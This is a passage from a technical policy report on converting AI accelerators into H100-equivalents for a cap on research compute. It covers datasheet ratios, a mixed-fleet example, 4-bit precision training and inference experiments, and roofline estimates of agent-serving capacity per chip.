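"8-bit" also has to mean 8-bit floating point. The H100 runs 8-bit integer and floating-point operations at the same speed, but Nvidia has cut back integer arithmetic in its newer chips. The GB300 rack performs only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations a second, or 333 trillion per GPU. A GB300 GPU would count as at most a sixth of an H100 if measured by integer rate.

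### Converting each chip to H100-equivalents

Dividing each figure by the H100's gives five possible conversion ratios for every chip.

| Chip | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 | 2.39 | 3.60 |
| Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 | 8.84 | 5.73 | 3.60 |
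| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.20 |

The TPU v7's ratios to the H100 all lie between 2.2 and 2.4, so a developer with only H100s and TPU v7s could use any of the five ratios and declare nearly the same total.

For the GB300, the calculation starts from the rack. Nvidia's 16-bit and 8-bit figures are sparse, so they need halving, while the 1,080 quadrillion for 4 bits is already dense. In trillions of operations per second:

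16-bit rate: 360,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 72 = 2,500, and 2,500 ÷ 989 = 2.53 H100e

8-bit rate: 720,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 72 = 5,000, and 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100e

4-bit rate: 1,080,000 ÷ 72 = 15,000, with no H100 rate to divide by

The TPP is the largest of three products:

2,500 × 16 = 40,000

5,000 × 8 = 40,000

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The 4-bit product is the largest, so the chip counts as 60,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.79 H100e by TPP. If the rule ignored 4-bit rates, the chip would count as 2.53 H100e again. The ratios are 8.0 ÷ 3.35 = 2.39 for memory bandwidth and 288 ÷ 80 = 3.60 for memory size.

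The GB300's predecessor, the GB200, does 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the two chips have the same 16-bit and 8-bit rates and the same memory bandwidth. Because of the extra credit for 4-bit arithmetic, a developer that replaced its GB200s with GB300s would still declare 50% more TPP-hours, even if its agents did all their arithmetic at 8 bits. IFP objects to TPP because it treats operations in different number formats as directly comparable, which they aren't for many AI workloads. This objection depends on how much a 4-bit operation is worth, which would have to be measured by experiment.

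All these ratios also assume the SXM version of the H100. Nvidia's datasheet lists a PCIe version with 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Measured against that chip, the GB300 would count as 3.3 H100e by 8-bit rate and 4.0 by bandwidth.

### The H20

No chip in the table depends more on the choice of measure than the H20:

8-bit rate: 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15 H100e

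TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 15,832 = 0.15 H100e

Memory bandwidth: 4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19 H100e

Memory size: 96 ÷ 80 = 1.20 H100e

US export controls limited arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia designed the H20 with arithmetic just under the limits and kept its memory fast. Shortly before mass production, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference, which is close to its lead in bandwidth. Benchmarks are the proper test of that figure, but a unit that counts the H20 as 0.15 of an H100 clearly understates its performance in inference.

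Prices support the same conclusion. Epoch AI calculates that the H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, measured by TPP. IFP estimates that Nvidia produced 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, but Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, so their demand is weak evidence of the chip's quality. By bandwidth, though, the H20 is cheaper. At the roughly $12,000 that Wccftech reports, it costs $3,000 per TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with about $8,400 for an H100 at Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000. A buyer who mainly wanted chips for decode would have had good reason to prefer the H20.

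A research cap based on 8-bit rates would reward the same choice. A developer could replace each H100 with 6.7 H20s and get eight times the memory bandwidth without changing its declared total. The replacement would need more space and networking, but it would comply with the cap.

A cap based on bandwidth would have the opposite weakness. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip with 20,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second but only 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The chip would count as 5.05 H100e by TPP and 0.60 by bandwidth. The H20 and the Rubin CPX show that chip makers can change arithmetic speed and bandwidth almost independently, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

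### One week of a mixed fleet

Suppose a developer has 1,000 of each of the six chips in the table and assigns them all to research for a week. A week has 168 hours, so the total is 6,000 × 168 = 1,008,000 accelerator-hours. For H100e-hours by 8-bit rate, the developer adds up the six ratios and multiplies by the number of chips of each type and the hours:

(1.00 + 0.15 + 2.53 + 8.84 + 2.33 + 0.66) × 1,000 × 168 = 2.61 million

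The developer calculates the other totals in the same way. For maximum FLOP, it adds up the peak rates instead and multiplies the sum by the 604,800 seconds in a week.

| Unit | Week's total | Share from Rubin | Share from H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 1.01 million | 17% | 17% |
| H100e-hours by 16-bit rate | 1.80 million | 38% | 1% |
| H100e-hours by 8-bit rate | 2.61 million | 57% | 1% |
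| H100e-hours by TPP | 2.82 million | 53% | 1% |
| H100e-hours by memory bandwidth | 2.25 million | 43% | 9% |
| H100e-hours by memory size | 2.18 million | 28% | 9% |
| TPP-hours | 44.7 billion | 53% | 1% |
| Maximum FLOP at 8 bits | 1.86 × 10²⁵ | 57% | 1% |
| Maximum FLOP at 4 bits | 3.02 × 10²⁵ | 70% | 0% |

The 4-bit total includes only the GB300s and Rubins because the other chips have no 4-bit rate. Those other chips can still run a model with 4-bit numbers by doing the arithmetic at 8 bits. Counting them at their 8-bit rates would raise the total to 3.52 × 10²⁵.

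Using a conversion ratio at all changes the total most, multiplying it by between 1.8 and 2.8. The next largest change comes from using 8-bit rates instead of 16-bit rates, which adds 45%. Without the Rubins, which have an unusually large speed-up at 8 bits, the 16-bit and 8-bit totals would differ by less than 1%. Older chips can count for less by their 8-bit rates. Google Cloud lists the TPU v5p at 459 trillion operations a second at both precisions, so it counts as 0.46 H100e by 16-bit rate and 0.23 by 8-bit rate.

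Moving from 8-bit rates to TPP adds only 8% to the fleet's total, almost entirely because of the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic. Misreading a datasheet could have a larger effect. Taking the GB300's 8-bit rate from the DGX page, for example, would raise the developer's 8-bit total by 16%.

These differences are large enough to decide whether the developer complies with a cap. If the cap were 2.2 million "H100-equivalent hours" a week, this fleet would be within it when measured by 16-bit rate or memory size, and over it by any of the other three measures.

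A fleet with equal numbers of six very different chips is an extreme case, though. IFP describes a real mixed fleet: in June 2025, xAI's Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. That comes to about 276,000 H100e by 8-bit rate and 293,000 by memory bandwidth, a difference of only 6%. For a developer that buys successive generations from one maker, the choice of H100e measure may hardly matter until a chip like Rubin arrives.

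### China's total in H100-equivalents

People also use H100e to compare countries, and this use has drawn sharper criticism. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates from both supply and demand that China has roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, but argues that such a figure is an incomplete measure. The article responds to Jensen Huang's suggestion that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many.

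ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest ones in a few tightly connected data centres and 600,000 H100s and H800s. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, of which 6.5 million are H20s, other older inference chips and repurposed general hardware. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models, because newer chips have faster memory and gain speed from 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit comparison ignores, and because a country with fewer, stronger chips needs to move less data between them.

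A newer chip has more memory bandwidth than an older one, but the two countries have equal arithmetic, so the relevant comparison is bandwidth per H100e. With H100e calculated from the 8-bit rate, the Ascend 910C has about 4.2 terabytes a second per H100e, the GB300 only 3.2 and the H20 nearly 27. If just half of Huaweiopolis's 6.5 million weaker chips were H20s, those alone would have the bandwidth of 3.9 million H100s. Nvidiana would have the bandwidth of about 2.7 million, even if all its newest chips were Rubins and all its older ones A100s. The example therefore supports ChinaTalk's claim that equal totals hide important differences, but the advantage in memory would probably belong to Huaweiopolis.

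The networking argument is stronger. Eight of Nvidia's B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, according to ChinaTalk, but only 14.4 terabytes a second for exchanging data with one another. Spreading a training run over several times as many chips requires more of these slower exchanges, which none of the five H100e measures accounts for. How much this matters depends on the chips and the work. Extra chips can sometimes close the gap: IFP estimates that Chinese companies could match the best American training clusters with H200s for about 50% more money. But H200s are much better than most of Huaweiopolis's chips.

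ChinaTalk accepts that total compute matters, particularly for spreading AI through an economy, and that FLOP/s may be the best basis for comparison for now. A rough total can be enough to compare whole countries because the gaps are so large. IFP estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026 if Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit rate, and 49 times as much if they are counted at their 4-bit rate. An earlier IFP estimate using TPP was 31 times. The choice of precision more than doubles the ratio, but the United States is ahead either way.

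The same totals could be adequate for some policies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. On IFP's figures, China's 2026 production would be between 2% and 5% of America's, which is below that limit at either precision. A research cap needs more accurate totals, because a developer that uses its full allowance is always close to the limit, where a 10% error can matter.

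The choice of measure would also matter more if the question were how many AI agents China could run. IFP's figure of 1.46 million H20s equals about 220,000 H100e by 8-bit rate and 1.74 million by memory bandwidth. If most of those chips are in China, switching from 8-bit rate to memory bandwidth would add more than a million H100e to a national total of under three million.

### Relying on published specifications

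The great advantage of datasheets is that anyone can check all the totals above with only public figures, multiplication and division. Two auditors who agree on the conventions will get the same answer. A chip's hardware also stays the same after sale, so an inspector who has identified the model can use the same ratio for as long as the chip is in service.

Published figures can change before the chips reach customers. Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin at CES in January 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to be closer to 20, because memory suppliers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements. Nvidia now lists 19.2. A regulator that set Rubin's ratio by bandwidth at launch would have used 6.57 H100e instead of 5.73, overcounting every Rubin-hour by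 15%. A table of official ratios would therefore need a date and a procedure for corrections.

Readers of datasheets also make errors. ChinaTalk lists the B200 at 10 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations a second, but Nvidia's table gives that figure as the sparse rate. If writers who specialise in the subject can confuse the two, a compliance department can too, which strengthens the case for one official table of ratios.

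Real workloads also fall short of the peak by different amounts on different chips. Epoch AI says the shortfall depends on software support, the design of the model and the rack, and the network. The 910C's nominal peak rate is three-quarters of an H100's, but IFP reports that Huawei's software is prone to malfunction and that the chips are less reliable than American ones, especially in large clusters. A total based on peak rates doesn't subtract the time such a chip may lose to failures.

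Some chips have no independent specifications to look up. Epoch AI's comparison of price and performance covers 24 chips, but not Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA or Tesla's Dojo, which the companies designed for their own use. For these chips, an auditor would probably have to run a standard test on a sample rather than accept the developer's figure.

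## Experiments on low-precision arithmetic: what a 4-bit operation is worth

When a developer's coding agents switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, a plain count of their operations stays the same, but a count weighted by bit length, as in Total Processing Performance (TPP), falls by half. Each operation is also less precise, so a third option is to weight each operation by how much it achieves, which somebody would have to measure.

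The weight of a 4-bit operation is the number of 8-bit operations that would achieve the same result. A plain count of operations sets this weight at 1, and TPP sets it at 0.5. If the true weight were below 0.5, developers would gain nothing from 4-bit arithmetic on a chip that runs it only twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and few would use it. If the true weight were close to 1, a cap on bit-weighted operations would let a developer nearly double its research by switching from 8 bits to 4.

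### How 4-bit formats work

A 4-bit floating-point number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, so 4-bit formats give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Converting a model's numbers to a lower precision is called quantisation.

If the largest number in a block is 0.9, dividing it by 6, the largest value available, gives a scale of 0.15. The software divides every number in the block by 0.15 and rounds to the nearest available value. The 0.9 becomes 6. A −0.25 becomes −1.67, which rounds to −1.5, and a 0.03 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0. Multiplying the rounded values by 0.15 gives 0.9, −0.225 and 0. Small numbers are rounded to 0 less often in small blocks because the numbers in them tend to be closer in size.

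The two main 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, differ in their block sizes (32 and 16 numbers) and in the scales they allow. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes both. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, so the scale in the example would have to go up from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.9 would come back as 1.0. NVFP4 allows fractional scales, so 0.9 would come back within a few per cent of its original value. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for each whole matrix, which keeps the block scales within range.

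Training needs further protection because small errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia rounds gradients (the corrections that training applies to the model) up or down at random, so 2.5 becomes 2 or 3 with equal probability and the errors tend to cancel. It also mixes the numbers in some blocks before rounding, to spread out any extreme value. Most importantly, it keeps some layers at higher precision. Training diverged when Nvidia used 4 bits for all the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications that do most of a model's arithmetic).

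A "4-bit" training run therefore mixes levels of precision. In Nvidia's largest run, 16% of the linear layers stayed at 16 bits. If operations are proportional to layers, the average bit length is 0.84 × 4 + 0.16 × 16 ≈ 5.9. A developer that multiplied its total operations by 4 would understate the bit-weighted total by about a third. Including the attention calculations, which also stayed at higher precision, would make the understatement larger.

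### Training experiments

In 2024 the evidence was against 4-bit training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. The models had 30 to 220 million parameters and saw up to 26 billion tokens. The aim was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and training data. Kumar and colleagues found that they could treat a model trained at low precision as a smaller model trained at high precision:

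effective parameters ≈ *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*))³

Here *N* is the actual number of parameters, *P* is the bit length and *γ* is a fitted constant. The cube appears because the model's weights, its intermediate results and its stored attention data each lose some precision. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute used by an operation is proportional to its bit length, and calculated that 7 to 8 bits gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

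Their full formula has separate constants for the three parts. With the published values, a model trained at 4 bits performs like one with about 19% of its parameters, and a model trained at 8 bits like one with about 83%. The weight of a 4-bit operation would then be 0.19 ÷ 0.83 = 0.23, less than half the weight used in TPP. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that such constants vary with the model and data. They also used simple integer formats with one scale for a whole matrix of intermediate results, without the small, separately scaled blocks that make newer 4-bit formats work.

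*QuEST* (2025) moved the best precision to around 4 bits by using a more accurate way of rounding during training. Later that year, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It was slightly ahead in mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and behind in coding (56.7% against 59.5%). Nvidia suspects that the coding gap is noise, but a real gap would matter for AI research because research agents use coding more than any other skill.

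The weight seems close to 1 judging by these scores, but lower judging by the loss. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% worse for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% worse at the end. Closing a gap of this size can take many more training tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* also reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Compared with 16-bit training, the loss was about 1.5% worse in NVFP4 and 2.5% worse in MXFP4. Training in MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

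Closing a gap of one percentage point therefore took 36% more computation. If the same rate applies to the remaining 1.5 points, NVFP4 would need about 59% more tokens to match 16-bit training (1.36^1.5 = 1.59), so each of its operations would be worth about 0.63 of a 16-bit operation. This rough estimate is probably slightly too high, since further reductions in loss usually get harder. It does show how a model can match another's test scores with effectively much less training.

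The MXFP4 result also shows a problem with any weight that depends only on bit length. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use 4-bit numbers, so their operations count the same under TPP, but an MXFP4 operation achieved only 1 ÷ 1.36 = 0.74 times as much as an NVFP4 one.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap to 16-bit training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% of the loss. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined several recent techniques and trained the same 8-billion-parameter design as Nvidia on a trillion tokens. Their gap was just under 1.2%, which gives a weight of about 0.69 at the rate above. On a larger model that activates 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token, the gap was 0.81%.

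### From a scaling law to a weight

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct source for weighting 4-bit operations. The researchers trained models with every linear layer in MXFP4 and fitted a scaling law in which low precision in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and low precision in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. Their baseline is 8-bit training, which they treat as lossless. With their method, a 4-bit model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens reaches the same loss as an 8-bit model with 0.64*N* parameters trained on 0.94*D* tokens.

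The usual formula for training operations, 6 × *N* × *D*, turns these figures into a weight:

4-bit run: 6 × *N* × *D*

8-bit run with the same loss: 6 × 0.64*N* × 0.94*D* = 0.60 × 6 × *N* × *D*

A 4-bit operation in training is therefore worth 0.60 of an 8-bit one. Inference has no backward pass, so only the parameter term matters. The 4-bit model uses 2 × *N* operations per token and the equivalent 8-bit model uses 2 × 0.64*N*, so a 4-bit operation in inference has a weight of 0.64.

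The same calculation for other methods shows how much the weight depends on the software:

| Method | Effective parameters | Effective data | Weight in training | Weight in inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer training, fitted by Kumar and colleagues | 0.23 | 1 (backward pass at higher precision) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| LUQ-INT4, as Castro and colleagues tested it | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Quartet | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

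LUQ-INT4 was the strongest earlier method in the comparison by Castro and colleagues. A regulator that wrote the best available weight into law in 2024 would have chosen about 0.23. Within a year, a developer using Quartet could have done more than twice as much training as the law assumed.

All these weights rest on strong assumptions. They use loss to measure what computation achieves, although a cap is meant to limit research. They also assume that precision has the same effect at every scale, and Castro and colleagues fitted their coefficients on models with only 30 million parameters. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise treats the parameter multiplier as constant across model sizes and amounts of data. But *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the multiplier varies with both, and with the number of values that share a scaling factor.

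Scale also matters for stability. When Agrusa and colleagues put all the linear layers of their 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even though a close variant of the recipe had worked on small models. They had to keep the last 15% of the network at 16 bits. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, far longer than most small experiments run.

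Still, the estimates from small and large models roughly agree. If 85% of a run's operations have Quartet's weight of 0.60 and the rest count in full, the average is 0.66, close to the 0.63 and 0.69 from the 8-billion-parameter runs. The agreement is partly luck, since the formats and recipes differ. But a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 for training seems reasonable for now, which makes TPP's 0.5 a bit low and a plain count much too high.

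TPP is less accurate when comparing 8-bit operations with 16-bit ones. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but if 8-bit training is close to lossless, the two are worth nearly the same. Bit length predicts how long an operation occupies the chip better than it predicts how much the operation contributes to training.

Even the saving in time is smaller than the bit length suggests. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters with their NVFP4 successor to Quartet. In theory, Nvidia's B200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit. They measured a speedup of at most 2.5 times in linear layers, and small layers didn't speed up at all because converting the numbers to 4 bits took too long.

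Multiplying the speed-up by the weight gives the gain per chip-hour. On a consumer GPU, the RTX 5090, Castro and colleagues measured speed-ups over 8-bit arithmetic of up to 1.8 times for training and 2.4 times for the forward pass alone:

Training: 1.8 × 0.60 = 1.08

Inference: 2.4 × 0.64 = 1.54

By this estimate, 4-bit arithmetic gives developers little benefit in training but lets them do about 50% more inference per GPU-hour. The figures come from single layers on one type of GPU, and the inference figure applies only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in prefill. But they suggest that 4-bit arithmetic matters more for a research cap, which would cover a lot of inference, than for a training threshold.

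### Inference on short and long tasks

Most developers who run models in "4 bits" store the weights in 4 bits but do the arithmetic in 16. They train a model at 16 bits, round its weights to 4 bits afterwards, and convert them back for each multiplication. This speeds up decode because the chip reads about a quarter as much weight data from memory for each token, but it doesn't change the number or precision of the operations.

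*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit models on reasoning problems. With GPTQ, a good rounding method, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, but the smaller model wrote 12% more reasoning before answering and the larger wrote 3.7% more. If an answer takes 12% more tokens, each token contributes 1 ÷ 1.12 = 0.89 as much, so the weights relative to the 16-bit models are about 0.89 and 0.96. With simple rounding to the nearest value, both models wrote over 40% more, which gives a weight of 0.70.

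The extra tokens can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of reasoning problems, the 4-billion-parameter model took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit version generated each token faster.

These weights are higher than Quartet's 0.64 partly because Lian and colleagues kept the arithmetic at 16 bits and measured correct answers, while Quartet does the arithmetic at 4 bits and derives its weight from loss. True 4-bit arithmetic probably also impairs reasoning more than 4-bit model weights alone. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), reducing only the model weights to 4 bits left accuracy and reasoning length close to the 16-bit baseline. Reducing the model weights, intermediate results and stored attention data all to 4 bits made the reasoning consistently longer, especially for small models and hard problems.

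Harder tasks lose more accuracy even when only the weights are quantized, because small errors have more chances to accumulate in long solutions. In tests by Lian and colleagues, scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed, but GPTQ lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 73% to 53%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to six answers, but the same model's average on the general tests fell by less than a point.

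An agent's work is longer still, though an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a user and calls software tools. It covered ten combinations of model and subject area, with 456 attempts for each precision. The final score did not change significantly in any of the ten.

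At 4 bits, Gemma-4-31B's score on telecom tasks fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, and the total number of such calls rose 2.5-fold. The score fell so little because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per attempt. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with only two failures allowed, the gap between 16 and 4 bits grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The other models had no comparable problem, and 8-bit weights caused almost no damage.

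Other tests of agents gave mixed results. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15% on realistic applications. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), coding agents with 4-bit weights could keep their overall accuracy while solving problems differently and failing in different ways. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found no detectable difference between 16 and 4 bits. It also found that a 9-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights was more accurate, used less memory and ran faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so a developer may do best to use the saved memory for a larger model.

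No single weight for a 4-bit operation fits every research task. When an agent writes code and reruns the tests until they pass, extra errors mainly slow it down, and the weight may be 0.9 or higher. But if an agent launches an expensive experiment and leaves it for a week, one bad setting could waste the whole run. The developer can see which precision works best for each job and will presumably choose it, but a regulator would struggle to set the weights. A rule that doesn't require knowing the weight is therefore better for a cap on research inference.

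### Rules for mixed-precision jobs

A developer could report its operations separately for each precision and let readers apply their own weights. This works fairly well for training. A run like Nvidia's would have one line for 4-bit operations and another for 16-bit operations, and if the accepted weight changed from 0.23 to 0.60, anyone could recalculate the old declarations.

For inference, the same report would miss the most common use of 4-bit numbers, which is storing weights. An agent with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic does only 16-bit operations. Two developers could therefore submit identical lines even if one stored its weights at 16 bits and the other at 4, and the second could be running many more agents on the same chips.

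Another rule is to count every job as if it ran at the chip's fastest supported precision. An inspector would only need the chip model and the hours, and a developer couldn't lower its total by misreporting a job's precision. But the rule overcounts operations in mixed-precision jobs. In a run like Nvidia's, 84 of every 100 operations are 4-bit and 16 are 16-bit. Suppose the chip does 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If a 16-bit operation takes one unit of time, the 100 operations take 84 ÷ 4 + 16 = 37 units. At the 4-bit rate, the chip could have done 37 × 4 = 148 operations in that time, so the developer would declare 48% too many.

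The overstatement matters only when a fleet mixes different chips, because with identical chips every total is proportional to chip time and the regulator can set the cap accordingly. A GB300, which runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, counts as 3.79 H100e by TPP and 2.53 by 8-bit rate. With Quartet's inference weight, its value in 4-bit prefill is 2.53 × 3 × 0.64 = 4.9 H100e. So the TPP ratio is too low for agents that use 4-bit arithmetic and too high for everything else. Developers would have a reason to move as much work as possible to 4 bits, because the chip would count the same toward the cap either way.

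The simplest rule is to count chip time and ignore precision, using one fixed ratio for each chip model, such as its 8-bit ratio. A developer that moves its agents to 4 bits would then get more work from the same declared hours, but the experiments suggest that this gain is limited. In prefill, it was about 1.5-fold at the speeds Castro and colleagues measured, and would be 1.9-fold on a GB300 at its peak rates. In decode, it depends on how much memory traffic the developer saves, and any extra tokens and failed attempts reduce it.

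For a cap on research inference, charging by chip time is probably the best of these rules. Its error is moderate, and it relies on hours and chip models, which outsiders can check more easily than operations. The developer should also report what share of those hours it ran at each precision, listing stored weights and arithmetic separately. The regulator could then see a move to 4 bits and tighten the cap. It might not have to tighten it again soon, because going below 4 bits has so far had significant drawbacks. At 3 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model that Lian and colleagues tested generated between 25% and 292% more reasoning than at 16 bits, depending on the rounding method.

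## Benchmarks of inference: how chips compare on the work a research cap would cover

If a cap counts research inference by chip time, every chip model needs a conversion ratio, which could come from a datasheet or a benchmark. For AI agents, the two ratios can differ by a factor of ten. Nvidia's GB300 counts as 2.4 to 3.8 H100s by datasheet measures, but about 25 in Epoch AI's model of agent work.

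### Why decode leaves the arithmetic units idle

For each token in decode, a chip reads the model's weights and also the stored context, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the session. It then does a fairly small amount of arithmetic. Engineers estimate how long such a step takes with the roofline model, which compares two times:

time to compute = operations ÷ peak rate

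time to read memory = bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip can compute and read from memory at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the speed. In decode, reading usually takes longer, because the chip fetches each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, as the technical note *Memory-Bound Inference* explains.

Take a model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, on one H100. The weights occupy 30 GB. For one agent and one token:

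time to compute = 2 × 30 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.03 milliseconds

time to read the weights = 30 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 9.0 milliseconds

Reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as computing with them. A developer can reduce the reading time per agent by serving many agents in one batch, because the chip then reads the weights once per step for all of them. But the chip must also hold each agent's stored context and read it at every step. If the context takes 50 kilobytes per token, 27,000 tokens add 1.35 GB per agent.

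Suppose each agent needs 50 tokens a second, so each step can take up to 20 milliseconds. The H100 can read 67 GB in that time, enough for the weights and 27 agents. The arithmetic for 27 agents takes about 0.8 milliseconds, so utilisation is roughly 4%. A chip with twice the peak rate and the same memory would serve no more agents.

The same calculation for other speeds, and for a GB300 with its 288 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, gives the following numbers of agents per chip:

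| Speed for each agent (tokens/s) | Agents on an H100 | Agents on a GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 191 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 27 | 96 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 8 | 51 | 6.4 |
| 110 | 0 | 31 | none |

At 20 tokens a second, memory size sets the limit, and at the higher speeds bandwidth does. At 110, the H100 spends nearly the whole step reading the weights and has no time left to read even one agent's context, so the ratio is undefined. The GB300 has only 2.39 times the H100's bandwidth, but its lead is larger than that in every row because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory and bandwidth on either chip, and only the remainder is available for the agents' contexts.

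The H200 also benefits from its extra bandwidth, which would let it serve 48 agents at 50 tokens a second, 1.8 times as many as the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, reports a measured gain of 1.9 times between chips with equal arithmetic performance but different bandwidth.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A real comparison also has to include larger models, which run on many chips at once. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index for this purpose on 9 November. The index models a chip's performance on fixed agentic workloads and uses the GB300 as the reference chip instead of the H100. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the main result is that a GB300 provides roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic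 work but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s.

Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. Nvidia sells the same silicon in two forms, a rack that links 72 GPUs (the GB300 NVL72) and a server that links eight (the HGX B300). According to Nexithon Technologies, the rack has about 1.9 times the server's capacity per GPU on the index.

The design of current models explains most of this. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If a developer spreads the experts over 72 GPUs, each GPU holds only a few and receives tokens for them from a large pool of agents, so it uses each weight it reads for more agents. With eight GPUs, each one holds nine times as many experts and has less memory left for stored context. Nvidia also credits software that overlaps communication with computation, so GPUs spend less time waiting for one another.

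A conversion ratio for agent work therefore depends on both the chip and the system it runs in. On Epoch AI's figures, the same chip would count as about 25 H100s in the rack and 13 in the server. An official table would need a separate row for each system, but an inspector could easily tell the two apart on site.

Li found that the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, only 1.8 times as much as its 8-bit compute. That gain is much smaller than the 25-fold ratio because fleets change gradually. Suppose a fleet has only H100s and GB300s, and a GB300 provides ten times as much agent capacity per unit of 8-bit compute. If the GB300s' share of that compute rose from 20% to 44%, the fleet's capacity per unit would rise 1.8-fold, from 2.8 to 5.0 times that of an all-H100 fleet. A single developer could move much faster. If it shifted all its agents from H100s to GB300s under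 a cap in 8-bit H100e, it could run about ten times as much agent work for the same declared total.

### Measured results

The index is a calculation, but several organisations measured chips on agent work in 2026. Their results support the conclusion that peak rates understate the newer chips' performance, though the ratios they report differ widely.

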